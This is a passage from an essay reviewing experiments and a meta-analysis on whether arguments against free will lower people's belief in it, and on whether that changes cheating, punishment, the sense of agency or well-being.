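Only the last two studies detectably lowered belief in free will. In all three studies that included a test, people who had read arguments against free will claimed slightly lower scores than other participants. Vohs and Schooler's results would predict the opposite, but none of these differences was significant. In the fifth study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.65 fewer correct answers to about 0.2 more, so any increase in cheating was probably small.

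Nadelhoffer and colleagues described the changes in belief as almost too small to matter, but their size depends on the measure. The figures in the table come from a questionnaire with several statements about free will. When people in the fourth study rated the single statement "I have free will" from 0 to 100, those who had read arguments against free will averaged 73 and the others 83. In the fifth study the gap was about 7 points. The fifth study is the most informative of the five because people's belief weakened and they still did not claim higher scores.

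The studies might have missed an effect if almost nobody cheated. A small chance of $10 is less tempting than an envelope of coins. The researchers also did not mark any group's tests themselves, so they could not tell how many of the claimed answers were false.

### How far belief moves, and whether behaviour follows

Schooler later worked with Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and others on a meta-analysis, *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, which covers 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, from searches that ended in August 2019. Texts, statements and videos against free will lowered people's belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of the comparison group believed in free will more strongly than the average person shown this material, compared with 50 per cent if the material had no effect.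 The average drop was 0.51 standard deviations in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones, and both drops were statistically significant.

The results for behaviour were much weaker. Across 23 experiments on antisocial behaviour and attitudes, including cheating, prejudice and refusing to help, people behaved 0.33 standard deviations worse after material arguing against free will. But the large effects came mostly from small experiments, and larger ones tended to find nothing. The average may therefore be too high, because a small experiment reaches significance only if its effect is large, and researchers often leave nonsignificant results unpublished. When Genschow and colleagues used two statistical methods to correct for this, both reduced the estimate to zero.

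These corrections can go too far, and the researchers said they had not shown that there was no effect. When they included only experiments that had changed belief, the average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.30 and no longer statistically significant. For cheating alone, they had only eight experiments, and the few that had both changed belief and found a large effect came mainly from Vohs and Schooler's original paper.

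A real but small effect would be hard to find. Genschow and colleagues point to research on other topics in which interventions changed people's behaviour about half as much as their intentions. If the same ratio applied to belief and behaviour, a drop in belief of 0.29 might change behaviour by about 0.15. An experiment would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that small, whereas Vohs and Schooler's first experiment had 30 people altogether.

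There is also little evidence that doubting free will makes people less vengeful. In nine experiments, people recommended slightly less punishment after reading a text against free will, but the difference was not statistically significant (−0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.07). Genschow and his colleagues had also found that such a text changed professional judges' beliefs about free will but not their judgements.

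### Whether acting feels different

If Wegner is right, people who doubt free will should still feel that they are doing things. Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* (2014). They had 51 students at Ghent University visit the laboratory twice, a week apart. The students read Crick's case against free will at one visit and his introduction to consciousness at the other.

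At each visit, the students did a clock task that measured intentional binding, or how close together in time an action and its effect seem. Over 200 trials, they also learned which of two keys produced which colour on a screen. The researchers then told them that the computer would sometimes produce the colour, and asked them to rate how certain they were that they had produced it themselves.

Binding averaged 100 milliseconds after the neutral text and 77 after the text against free will. This difference was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .048), which counts just differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gave p = .097. Ratings of control did not differ detectably between the two visits.

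Crick's argument had the opposite effect on 11 of the students, who reported stronger belief in free will after reading it. Their binding rose from 76 to 97 milliseconds, while that of the other 40 dropped from 107 to 71. Lynn and colleagues took this as a sign that binding had followed belief, but the rise among the 11 was not statistically significant, and they presented the analysis as exploratory. Henk Aarts, a member of the team, had earlier found with Kees van den Bos that people who believe more strongly in free will show more binding, but that correlation can't establish that the belief produces the binding.

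A result so close to the threshold is weak evidence until a larger experiment supports it. Genschow and colleagues found too few experiments on such basic processes to combine their results, and noted that another team had failed to reproduce a related effect.

Even if the result is sound, it only slightly weakens Wegner's claim that the feeling of will persists in people who know it is an illusion. Binding was still about three-quarters as strong after the text against free will, and it is a poor measure of how much control people feel. The unchanged ratings fit Wegner's prediction better, but the students could use what they had learned about the keys to judge whether they had produced a colour, whatever they thought about free will. Neither task measured whether pressing the key felt willed. Wegner's best evidence that the feeling persists is still his own report that studying the illusion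 had not freed him from it.

### What the readers had been told

Most of the texts used in this research argue for determinism or against free will in general, for example by saying that genes and surroundings control people. They don't describe Wegner's findings, such as that hearing a word at the right moment can make people more likely to say they intended to stop a cursor. Crick's passage may come closest to Wegner's stronger claims. Nadelhoffer and colleagues describe it as an argument for an "esoteric kind of epiphenomenalism", and suspect that it confuses people or fails to persuade them. In the meta-analysis, it lowered belief in free will by only 0.17.

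Nahmias's surveys suggest that determinism troubles people less than bypassing, the idea that their conscious thoughts make no difference to what they do. Many readers could therefore accept every statement about genes and still see no excuse for cheating. To test Young's fear, researchers would have to convince people that bypassing is true and then observe how they behave.

According to the meta-analysis, the texts also weaken belief in a mind separate from the body about as much as they weaken belief in free will, and they slightly strengthen belief in fate. If readers did behave worse, any of these changes could be the reason. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*, a 2023 study listed in *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, part of FORRT's online record of replications, again found that people who believed more strongly in free will were more willing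 to help. But as its title indicates, belief in a separate mind predicted helping better.

The effect may also be short-lived. Experiments that measured belief immediately after the reading found an average drop of 0.38, while those that first gave people another task found a drop of 0.21. These were different experiments, but the comparison suggests that the effect starts to fade within a single session. Genschow and colleagues left open whether hearing the same message repeatedly over a longer period would have a larger effect. The 2026 survey of 44 countries went beyond the laboratory, but it recorded people's existing beliefs, so it can't show what happens when someone gives them up.

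### Free-will belief and well-being

Nadelhoffer and colleagues cite research in which people who believed more strongly in free will also tended to feel less helpless, be more satisfied with their decisions, get better marks and receive better ratings from their supervisors. Together with the finding that such people report more positive feelings, this could suggest that Wegner's readers have something to lose if he weakens their belief in free will.

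But people's answers about free will may partly reflect how much control they have over their own lives. ISSEP's *Belief in Free Will*, an article from a society for existential psychology, describes differences in this belief as differences in how much control people think they have over their actions. When people recall times they felt free, they mention acting deliberately, reaching their goals and behaving morally. A woman with good health, savings and a job she chose has many such times to recall, and the same circumstances would make her happier whatever she believed about determinism.

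Researchers distinguish belief in free will from self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a particular thing, but in practice the two are hard to separate. Vohs and Schooler tried to strengthen people's belief in free will partly by having them tell themselves that they could override the influence of their genes and environment. That statement could encourage someone trying to give up smoking even if it did not change their view of free will.

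Some experiments have reported that people find life less meaningful, or feel less like themselves, after reading arguments against free will. Genschow and colleagues had too few of these experiments to combine the results. To learn whether belief in free will itself matters to well-being, researchers would have to weaken that belief without telling people that they can't control what they do. Wegner's narrower claim might work for this, since someone can accept that the feeling of will is only an estimate and still expect to keep their promises.
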